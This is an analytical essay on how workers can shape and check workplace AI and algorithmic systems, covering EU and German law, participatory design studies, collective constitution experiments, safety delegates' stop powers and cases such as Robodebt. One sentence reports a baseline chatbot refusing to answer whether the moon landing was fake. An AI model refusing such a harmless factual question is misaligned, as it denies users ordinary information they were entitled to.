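EU law gives workers much less say than German law does. A 2002 directive requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Article 26(7) of the 2024 AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk AI system at work. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists the high-risk workplace systems, which include tools for hiring, evaluating performance, allocating tasks, monitoring workers and deciding on promotion or dismissal. As Covington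 notes, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover an ordinary writing assistant.

This duty to notify workers has not started yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A warehouse worker whose employer bought a task-allocation program in 2025 may therefore never receive the notice.

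Some protection already applies. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Freshfields notes that the Act does not affect national duties to inform and consult workers, so a German works council can already insist that employers get its consent. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* cites Spain, where employers must already inform workers' representatives about the algorithms they use, and Portugal, where they must inform each affected worker.

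Workers managed by an app have the weakest position under German law. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled on delivery areas that a company ran entirely through an app. It held that an area without an independent organisation of its own cannot elect a works council, as Buse's *BAG on platform work* reports. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes earlier rulings by three regional courts that instructions from an app or AI do not count as on-site management. A council elected for a larger unit may still represent couriers in such areas. But as a company hands more of a local manager's job to software, it becomes harder for workers there to elect their own works council, which could negotiate over that software.

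The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the EU's main law for platform workers. It forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision systems, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to assist the representatives. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with the representatives, how the systems' decisions affect workers. Neither the Norwegian data agreement nor the German consent right guarantees such a regular review.

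Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Where a state has missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The directive also covers only platforms, so a supermarket that schedules its staff by algorithm has no duties under it. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces, and the Commission had planned to address this in a Quality Jobs Act at the end of 2026. A proposal would still have to pass the Parliament and the Council, so workers cannot rely on it for some years.

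### Could it work in the United States?

Kraft and Bansler doubted in 1992 that the Scandinavian approach could work in the United States. Only about 15 per cent of American workers belonged to unions, far fewer than in Scandinavia. The law covered little beyond minimum wages, safety and pensions, and put almost no pressure on employers to cooperate. Unions had rejected participation as a subject for negotiation, and surveys showed that most workers were hostile to unions. Kraft and Bansler also thought that managers had taken over words such as "empowerment" for their own purposes, and used teams to get more work out of people.

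Some of these reasons have weakened. TechEquity (2025), an American advocacy group, reports that approval of unionisation is historically high and considers union contracts the most effective way for workers to influence technology. Unions have also begun to negotiate over AI. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Labour Organization, includes cases from North America.

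The Writers Guild of America won the best-known terms on AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months against the film and television producers. Under that contract, a studio could not require a writer to use AI and had to disclose whether any material it gave a writer was AI-generated. AI-generated text did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit. The studios also agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their current and planned use of AI.

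These terms are stronger than a Norwegian steward's right to a hearing, and they cover matters that a German works council cannot veto. But they are a poor test of Kraft and Bansler's argument, because Kraft and Bansler were asking whether a local union could study its employer's systems and design alternatives. The writers' union was strong, bargained with a whole industry and could stop production.

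Their main reason has become stronger, since only about one American worker in ten now belongs to a union. German law avoids this difficulty by giving rights to a works council, which non-members can also elect. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids an employer to set up or support a body that deals with it on the workers' behalf, a rule Congress made to stop companies from creating unions they controlled. A German-style works council would therefore probably need a change in federal law, and until then a claims handler without a union contract depends on whatever the employer chooses to offer.

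## 2019 to 2026: asking workers what AI systems should value

Labour law can require employers to listen to workers, but it does not help anyone find out what workers want. Norwegian metalworkers had this problem in the early 1970s, when researchers asked for their goals for computer systems that most of them had hardly discussed. Since 2019, researchers and AI companies have tried new ways of asking, usually without a union. In one, each person trains a small statistical model of their own preferences, and the models then vote. In another, a sample of the public writes principles for a language model. In the Scandinavian approach, workers elect representatives who negotiate with the employer. This identifies some things that both newer methods miss, but it also misses some things itself.

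### Models that vote for people

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe an algorithm they designed with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the organisation, a dispatcher chooses a charity to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher might handle over 100 donations. Because dispatchers often chose what was convenient, 20 per cent of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations. The algorithm had to balance need and distance. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas.

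The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from charities, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen completed every step over a year.

1. The researchers chose eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area a charity serves and the weeks since its last donation.
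2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities and said which should get the donation. A program estimated from the answers how much weight the person gave to each factor.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own rule, by giving points to each factor.
4. Participants compared the learned model with their own rule on 50 new pairs. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model, and five chose their rule.
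5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the charities that could take it, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

The learned model scores a charity for each person as a weighted sum, *β · x*, where *x* lists the charity's values on the factors and *β* lists the person's weights. Suppose a volunteer gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A charity with 0.6 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time scores 0.7. A closer charity in a richer area, with 0.3 and 0.1, scores 0.5. The estimate allows for people sometimes choosing the lower-scoring charity.

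The voting rule is the Borda count. With three charities, each model gives two points to the charity it ranks first, one to the second and none to the third, and the highest total wins. On average, participants gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, the charities 24, the volunteers 19 and the donors 11. The dispatcher sees the top twelve charities, with each group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice.

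The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had handled in 2018. The half of the charities that received the least would have got about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5 per cent, and the median distance would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The result is good, but it comes from a simulation in which no volunteer had to accept a trip and no charity could turn the food away.

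What participants learned along the way may matter more to anyone who wants to find out what workers value. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but some volunteers' models gave the charities' needs equal weight. One staff member reflected that the organisation tends to hear from people who complain. The way of asking also changed the answers. When another staff member wrote her own rule, she favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of options, she thought of daily operations and favoured short trips. She finally chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice.

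The charities' clients, who eat the food, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that charity staff spoke for them because the clients knew little about the delivery process and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

### A public sample writes the principles

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a training method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains the model to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, let members of the public write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

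The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions, to vote on one another's statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements. Before counting the votes, the researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and statements that the developer's training method could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

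Polis sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, one about twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of people who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other, rather than by its overall popularity. They included the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

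The rule protects a group that disagrees with the majority. A statement accepted by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74 and is included. A statement accepted by 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group scores 0.67 and is left out, although about as many people accept it overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule.

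But the protection covers only the groups that the sorting identifies. Suppose 650 people are in one group and 350 in the other, and the larger group includes 50 translators who reject the statement "The AI should translate any text a user gives it". If everyone else accepts the statement, it scores 0.92 and becomes a principle. The sample had no quota for occupations, so nobody would know that the objectors were the people whose work the principle affected.

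The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

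The experiment shows that principles from the public can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed the principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often the hardest part. A claims handler and a manager may both want an AI system to be "helpful and fair" but disagree about whether it should tell a customer how to appeal.

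Later exercises left even more of the decisions to the company. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. When a model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposals and adopted some of the proposals after an internal review, which also considered its safety policy and product plans. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

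Before an earlier exercise in 2023, OpenAI promised to consider and respond to the results, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. The promise resembles the Norwegian employer's duty to hear stewards and give reasons, but it was not enforceable in court.

Anthropic developed its January 2026 constitution differently, with help from experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks colleagues and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Experts may well write a more coherent document than a thousand strangers would, but consulting them is not the same as asking the public. OpenAI still says, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in collective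 alignment.

### Representatives who negotiate

In the Scandinavian tradition, the workers who say what they want from a system also try to get the employer to accept it. Union members discuss a planned system, sometimes in their own study group, and a steward turns their conclusions into demands. The table compares this approach with the two newer methods.

| | *WeBuildAI* | Public constitution | Negotiation |
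|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | 23 people from four groups connected with the service | 1,002 US adults | Union members or employees, through representatives they elect |
| Form of the answer | A ranking of charities for each donation | Short written principles | Demands, then clauses in an agreement |
| Who has to act on it | The dispatcher, who may choose differently | The developer, if it decides to use them | The employer, once it has signed |
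| How conflicts are settled | Weighted votes | Statements that one opinion group rejects drop out, and the model balances the rest | Bargaining; if it fails, usually management's decision, or arbitration where the law provides for it |

Only negotiation can produce an answer that binds the employer, and only if the two sides agree or an arbitrator rules. The other methods have the advantage of recording what each person thinks, whereas a steward may speak for 200 members after hearing from 15 of them.

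### Ten carers and two schedules

An invented example shows how the methods can give different results. A home-care firm must choose between two settings for an AI system that will plan its ten carers' visits. Schedule A starts early and packs the visits together so that everyone finishes sooner. Schedule B makes smaller changes. The firm asks each carer to rate both against the present schedule, from −10 (much worse) to +10 (much better).

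| | Eight carers, each | Two carers, each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | +4 | −10 | +1.2 |
| Schedule B | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Schedule A, with a later start for the two | +3 | 0 | +2.4 |

Schedule A has the higher average, so a firm that goes by averages chooses it. But the two carers have young children and cannot start work before the school opens, so they would probably have to resign, and the average doesn't show this. The Borda count shows even less, because it uses only the order of preference. Schedule A wins by eight points to two, and would win by the same margin even if the two carers had rated it only slightly below B.

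A steward who talks to the two carers will learn the reason for the −10. In negotiations, the steward can then suggest a later start for them, which was not an option on the form. Even if each of the others loses a point by covering the early visits, this is better on average than either of the firm's schedules. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that technical experts often fix the options before they ask anyone to rank them.

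A more sophisticated rule could also protect the two carers, such as one that excludes any schedule someone rates below −5. But in a team of ten, people would soon learn that they can veto a schedule by rating it −10. Lee and colleagues thought that participants in *WeBuildAI* had little to gain from exaggerating, since each person's model fed into many decisions that nobody could predict. That reasoning doesn't apply to a single choice between two schedules, where everyone can see how their rating will affect the result.

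Now suppose the steward is one of the eight. The two carers are agency workers who do not belong to the union and cannot vote for the steward. The firm offers to pay for travel time between visits if the union accepts Schedule A without changes. The steward's members gain from both parts of the deal, and the steward signs. The agreement binds the firm, but it is worse for the two carers than a survey, which would at least have recorded their ratings of −10. The perforator typists at Swedish newspapers were in a similar position when the graphic workers drew up requirements for new equipment.

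The remedy takes fairly few resources. The firm or the union can survey everyone the system affects, including agency staff, and the steward can bring the lowest ratings to the talks as well as the averages. If the agreement does not meet a serious objection, the steward then has to explain why. This does not guarantee a fair result, but it makes it harder for a representative to overlook people by accident or to claim afterwards that nobody complained.

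### The Aarhus framework

The most thorough attempt to bring the Scandinavian tradition to AI is *Participatory AI*, which nearly 50 researchers wrote in 2025, most of them at Aarhus University. They include Susanne Bødker, who worked on the printers' project of the 1980s. They take five principles from participatory design:

- *Mutual learning*: designers learn how people work, and the people learn what AI can do and how it adapts to them.
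- *Future alternatives*: the group explores several possible systems instead of treating one kind of AI as inevitable.
- *Artifact ecologies*: a new system has to fit the tools and routines that people already use.
- *Empowerment and mediation*: AI should be an instrument that people control, and should strengthen groups as well as individual users.
- *Emancipatory practices and democracy*: design serves some interests at the cost of others, so people with less power need a real say in it.

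The researchers applied the principles to five projects, including one at the toy maker LEGO, where quality inspectors measure parts to catch production errors. The inspectors change jobs often, so they have little time to learn each task. The designers visited the workplace, interviewed inspectors and held workshops before choosing any technology. They found that many errors came from parts that are almost symmetrical, which an inspector can easily measure the wrong way round.

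The idea of using AI to guide the measurements came out of the same sessions. The designers demonstrated several ways to show the guidance, including glasses that add images to what the wearer sees. The inspectors rejected the glasses in favor of an ordinary display, and further experiments led to a screen set into the table. When an inspector puts a part on it, a camera and an image-recognition model identify the part and its orientation, and arrows show where to measure. Inspectors needed less help from manuals and supervisors and could plan more of their work themselves.

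The inspectors influenced this system, because an employer who skipped the workshops might have bought the glasses. They helped shape only the problem and the interface, since the researchers chose the AI methods alone. The researchers admit that the case has no "deep democracy aspects", that it was difficult to get time with the inspectors, and that nobody studied the long-term effects. They also argue that the system takes no skill away, because no one could learn to tell thousands of similar parts apart. That is plausible, but arrows showing a worker where to measure are fairly similar to the instructions that the repair workers at Örebro resisted in the 1970s. A steward would also want to know whether the camera could record how fast each inspector works.

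In another of the five projects, participants had some influence on the model itself. Danish high-school students labelled the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and the project trained language models on their labels and brought the models back to the classes. The students had to discuss what made a good example, and their answers affected what the model did. A group of claims handlers could label old claims in the same way, and the labels would record their judgement more exactly than a list of principles would.

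The framework focuses on systems that others build on top of foundation models. Its writers say that training a foundation model can cost more than a billion dollars, and that no community-based process can realistically overcome such barriers of money and scale. They raise questions about the underlying models but do not claim to answer them. This limit is sensible for a design method, but it means the method has little to offer a worker who objects to the foundation model itself. A Danish research network, also called Participatory AI, plans to develop the framework further between 2026 and 2028.

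### Late invitations and participation washing

Most projects described as participatory involve people less than the LEGO project did. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. They found that most projects consulted people about particular settings instead of giving them power over the main design decisions. *Participatory AI* also reports their finding that most participation came late, after developers had settled the basic design. The Danish studies of the 1980s had found the same about computer systems.

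The interviewed researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money. Some used stand-ins, either people who spoke for a group or algorithms that represented it. The models in *WeBuildAI* are careful stand-ins because each person trained and checked their own. A language model that answers as an imaginary warehouse worker is a much worse stand-in because no actual warehouse worker can correct it.

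*Participatory AI* discusses a 2024 paper by Suresh and colleagues, who call the limit on communities' control over foundation models a "participatory ceiling". They suggest working around it by adding a layer for each field between the foundation model and individual products. Nurses, for instance, might not be able to influence how a company trains its general model, but hospitals could jointly maintain the data and rules that adapt it to nursing. Such a layer would also spread the cost of adaptation, which was a weakness of the nurses' system of the 1980s.

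Sloane and colleagues make a sharper criticism, which they call participation washing. A company invites people to contribute, takes what is useful and presents the result as democratic, but the contributors don't benefit or have any say in decisions. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that much current practice exploits communities instead of empowering them. Corbett and colleagues, also cited in the Aarhus paper, found that most recent participatory AI research only informs or consults people.

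One reply is that poor participation is a reason to do it better. Meg Young, who studies technology governance, argues in Tech Policy Press that the people AI affects most can point developers to real-world problems. She and her colleagues also hold that participation can grow if someone funds it, as companies funded the growth of commercial AI. The best example in the Aarhus paper is a project by Nekoto and colleagues, in which people without formal training helped to build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. These participants contributed data the systems could not have existed without, rather than only commenting.

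AI companies could reply that a limited consultation is better than none and misleads nobody if they are honest about its limits. This reply works only if they do not later cite the consultation as proof that the public approves of their decisions. Huang and colleagues warned that their own method could distract from public influence over how AI companies are run.

The charge of participation washing is easier to judge case by case. Participants should know beforehand which decisions they can affect, and should hear afterwards what changed and why the rest did not. OpenAI reported back fairly well on its 2025 survey, publishing the data and saying that it had turned down some proposals. But it gave participants little power, since it chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made every decision. An employer's AI workshop should be judged the same way. Even if staff enjoy it, the workshop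 is participation washing if the firm has already signed the contract and they may only choose the chatbot's name.

### What the employer can change

Whether workers' answers can have any effect depends largely on who controls the choice they are asked about. The invented insurer that sorts claims with an AI product controls more than it may realise:

| Choice | Who can change it | A question for the claims handlers |
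|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The insurer | Should the system only sort claims, or also settle them? |
| Instructions | The insurer, within the developer's limits | Which claims should come first? |
| Data | The insurer, for what it feeds in | Should the system see a customer's earlier claims? |
| Thresholds | The insurer, if the product allows it | How sure should the system be before it acts alone? |
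| Human review | The insurer | Who checks the results, and how long do they get? |
| Extra training on the firm's own examples | The vendor, or the insurer if it has the means | Which old decisions were good ones? |
| The foundation model's training data and built-in principles | The developer | What does it get wrong that instructions cannot fix? |

Where to set a threshold is often the clearest question of value, even though it looks technical. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, of which 60 are urgent. The product scores each claim, and a handler looks at any claim above the threshold the same day. With a high threshold, handlers see 50 claims, 40 of them urgent, and 20 urgent claims wait. With a lower one, they see 120 claims, 54 of them urgent, and only 6 urgent claims wait. Catching 14 more urgent claims means checking 70 more claims a week. At half an hour each, that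 takes 35 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

The handlers know better than the vendor what happens to a family that waits a week for help with a burst pipe, and the vendor doesn't know how tired the handlers are on a Friday. The insurer can act on the handlers' answer at once, and the stewards can negotiate over the extra job. If the insurer asks the handlers about their values in general, they will probably say that urgent cases should come first, which doesn't help anyone set the threshold.

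Instructions are less reliable because the developer decides how much weight they carry. According to the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude's 2026 constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions first, those of the businesses that use Claude second, and those of individual users third. An insurer can tell the system never to comment on a handler's speed, but it cannot override the developer's rules, and a handler's instructions rank below both. This ranking may protect workers if the developer forbids something their employer wants. It also means that an agreement between the insurer and its stewards binds the insurer but not the model.

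The insurer can work around a fault in the foundation model itself but cannot fix it. If the model misreads claims written in poor Norwegian, the insurer can send all such claims to a person, which limits the harm but takes up working time. It can also ask the vendor for another model, or join other customers in demanding a correction.

Employers and unions should therefore sort their questions this way before putting them to workers. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". If the handlers spend an afternoon discussing how a foundation model should be trained, and the insurer can do nothing with their conclusions, fewer of them are likely to come when the insurer asks about the threshold. Their views on the foundation model are still worth collecting, provided the insurer tells them that it can only pass on their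 objections, and later reports the developer's answer to them.

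## 1977 to 2026: workers who report and stop harmful systems

A schedule or a claims filter can do everything the staff asked for and still hurt people in cases nobody discussed. For workers to stop such a harm, someone has to notice it, be able to show that it is real, and be able to report it safely. The report then has to reach a person who can change or stop the system, and that person has to do so.

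Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how an alert system at a Nevada hospital flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and prescribed a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

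Hart was lucky that a doctor was standing nearby, and the doctor changed only one patient's treatment. To protect the next patient with failing kidneys, somebody would have had to change the alert or the protocol that turned it into an order.

### What staff can and cannot see

Developers usually test a medical model on stored records before release. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, points out that the records leave out much of what nurses see, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. These tests also don't show what the hospital does with the model's results. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy makes bedside staff check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are in danger. A test on records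 could have counted the false alarms but could not have measured the time taken from those patients.

Workers are much worse at spotting a bias spread over many cases. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects 4 per cent of claims from native speakers and 8 per cent from everyone else. A handler who follows up 25 claims a month from the second group will find about two wrong rejections, when the lower rate would give one, and cannot tell that difference from bad luck. Forty handlers who pool their cases will find about 80 instead of 40, which is unlikely to be chance, but they need the insurer's records to do this. Obermeyer found racial bias in algorithms that hospitals use to screen 100 to 150 million people a year, and no single ward could have seen it.

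A system's benefits can be just as hard to see. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported in 2024 that Kaiser nurses had complained of false and missed alarms from a program that warns when a patient is getting worse. Kaiser says the program, in use at 21 hospitals, saves about 500 lives a year, which would be about two a month at each hospital. A nurse who answers false alarms on every shift would hardly notice the lives saved, so the nurses' complaints, though good evidence about the alarms, are poor evidence about whether to keep the program.

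Workers find it hard to notice that they are slowly losing a skill. After three years of checking how the system sorts claims, a claims handler may not realise that she would now miss an urgent one on her own, and colleagues who joined later never learned to find one. An employer can test for this twice a year by having the handlers sort a batch of claims without the system.

### The power to halt dangerous work

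In Norway and Sweden, safety delegates, who are employees who look after their colleagues' health and safety, can stop dangerous work themselves. According to the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, a delegate who considers employees' life or health to be in immediate danger may halt the work if nothing else can avert the danger. The halt may go no further than the delegate thinks necessary, and it lasts until the inspectors decide. The delegate must tell the employer the reason without delay and is not liable for the firm's losses.

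The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* sets out the procedure there:

1. The delegate tells the employer that the work has stopped, and writes down what the danger is.
2. If the employer agrees, it fixes the problem, and work starts again when the delegate also thinks it is safe.
3. If the employer disagrees, it calls the Authority, which normally inspects the same day or the next. The Authority either prohibits the work or lets it resume at once.
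4. Either side can appeal to a court within three weeks.

A safety representative's stop leaves written evidence. The paper workers' union Pappers has a form for it, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), which asks for the risks, what might happen if work continues, and any suggested remedy.

When a safety delegate stops work, the work stays stopped while the two sides argue. A data steward can object to a running system but cannot stop it. A German works council can withhold consent before a system starts, but only if it knows about the system by then. A safety delegate can act on a problem as soon as it is discovered, even if the system is already running.

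But the delegate's power to stop work covers only immediate danger to people at work. Suppose a home-care firm's scheduling software sends a carer alone to a client who has attacked staff. If the firm will not send a second person, the delegate can halt the visit. If the software leaves no time for breaks and the carers' backs get worse over a year, nobody is in immediate danger. A Swedish delegate then has to use the slower route in the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Safety representatives*, which means demanding measures from the employer and turning to the Authority if the answer is unsatisfactory. If the software drops a client's evening visit and the client misses a dose of medicine, the delegate cannot use the power because the danger is to the client. Most of the harms that people fear from AI decisions, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a missed diagnosis, also affect the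 people being served rather than the workers.

Workers must also be willing to serve as safety delegates. *Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* forbids anyone to hinder a delegate. But Arbetsmiljöverket's report to the government, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), describes union focus groups in which people spoke of fearing conflict with managers and colleagues and said that insecure jobs keep people from volunteering. Sweden has about 96,000 delegates, but in the unions of the Swedish LO the number fell from 64,400 in 2012 to 54,500 in 2020. Reporting is probably least safe in workplaces with temporary staff, where a bad schedule can also do a lot of damage.

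### Do safety representatives prevent injuries?

The best evidence on whether representatives catch harm comes from physical injuries, which researchers have counted for decades. The most influential British study, *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), used a 1990 survey of workplaces to compare 432 private factories according to who dealt with health and safety. *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey. The table shows both sets of estimates for the main arrangements, in injuries per 1,000 employees.

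| Who deals with health and safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Unions still claim, for example in the TUC's *The Union Effect*, that union safety committees halve the injury rate. The claim comes from the figures in the first column, but even there, committees without any union-chosen members did nearly as well. The large gap is gone in the second column, and the differences in these rows are not statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues blame the design, which used data from 432 factories to estimate the effects of 42 variables. Some categories held only 13 factories, so small differences in how the researchers sorted factories changed the results a great deal.

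It is also hard to tell whether unions reduce injuries. *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces, so a simple comparison can make them look useless or even harmful. Using a 1998 survey, and allowing for injuries and joint arrangements to influence each other, Nichols and colleagues estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with some joint arrangement and 36 without. Their other tests showed much less of a difference. They conclude only that health and safety should not be left to management alone, which is about as much as the British data can support.

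The American evidence is stronger. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, followed more than 2,600 underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010, about 355 of which had a union for at least part of that time. She compared injuries per hour worked, adjusting for factors such as each mine's size, age, district and mining method. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths were rare, with 353 in all.

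Union mines also reported about a third more injuries of other kinds, such as strains that build up over time. Morantz's explanation is that a broken arm is hard to hide, while a sore back is recorded only if the miner feels free to report it. Similarly, a firm whose staff can safely complain about AI should have more complaints on record than one whose staff cannot, so a regulator who only counted complaints would target the wrong firm.

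Morantz cannot rule out that union miners were older or more experienced. If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most researchers think, the true effect is larger than her estimate. Union mines' advantage in traumatic injuries was clear only from about 1999 and was greatest in large mines. Union safety committees could inspect the mine, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut a hazardous section. The power to shut a section resembles the Nordic stop power, but the study does not separate its effect from those of other union activities.

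A better way to isolate the effect of unions is to compare workplaces where a union barely won a recognition vote with workplaces where it barely lost, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. Using this method, Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022), in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety*, found no detectable effect on the average accident rate in American workplaces. Rates did fall among workplaces that already had few accidents, most clearly in manufacturing and larger bargaining units. Sojourner and Yang (2022), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, used the same kind of comparison to study inspections. Where the union had won, inspections were more frequent, more often included a labour representative, and led to more recorded violations and higher penalties. So there is good evidence that unions bring hazards to the attention of someone with power to act,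 but patchier evidence that they reduce injuries.

### Robodebt and the Swedish benefit offices

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how little the early steps achieve on their own. To find overpaid welfare benefits, the government took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived only on benefits for the other half, averaging gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported no income. The government then sent her a notice for a debt that she had to disprove.

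Staff noticed the error because they had previously checked such mismatches by hand, and they could show it with one line of arithmetic. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about it in early 2017, and the public service union took its members' concerns to a Senate inquiry the same year. The warnings failed at the fourth step. They reached people who could have stopped the scheme, but the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. According to the Royal Commission that reported in July 2023, officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. The government gave up the practice only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case brought by a benefit recipient. By then it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion.

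In 2017, the Swedish town of Trelleborg began letting software decide many applications for social assistance, the benefit of last resort. Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union for social workers, asked how the program worked and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman when the town did not provide the information. Without the program's rules, the union could hardly show whether the decisions were right. A journalist later obtained the code by going to court. A Norwegian data steward in the same office would have had a right to the documentation.

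When Kungsbacka, near Gothenburg, set out to copy the Trelleborg model, 12 of the 16 social workers in the unit resigned in protest before the system had harmed anyone. Resignations on that scale are difficult to ignore, but they also remove the people most likely to spot a wrong decision later, so they are a poor substitute for a right to be heard.

A safety delegate could not have halted the Australian or Swedish decisions, because the people who risked losing money were not employees.

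### Hospitals

Hospital staff have had somewhat more success. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California began putting BioButtons, sensors that track heart rate, temperature and breathing, on the chests of patients in a bone marrow transplant unit. Scientific American reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a representative of the California Nurses Association, had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout, as the union's contract allowed. The nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert, but Beebe said they got few clear answers.

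Managers told the nurses that the device could help detect strokes early. Beebe objected that it measured signs that change late in a stroke and did not measure early ones, such as slurred speech. Its alerts flagged changes but gave no specifics. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were catching the sickest patients faster than the device did, and the hospital says the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

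The hospital does not credit the union, and the nurses' objections may not have affected the decision. Running the BioButton alongside the hospital's existing monitors did affect it. At the second step, the hospital could compare the devices instead of choosing between a nurse's word and a vendor's.

A Swedish case directly involves a safety delegate, although the system, a hospital records program called Millennium, was not AI. VGLF (2025), a regional doctors' union, writes in an annual report by its Borås hospital branch that it asked management for months to introduce the program one unit at a time, or to test it first on whole chains of emergency care, but management did neither.

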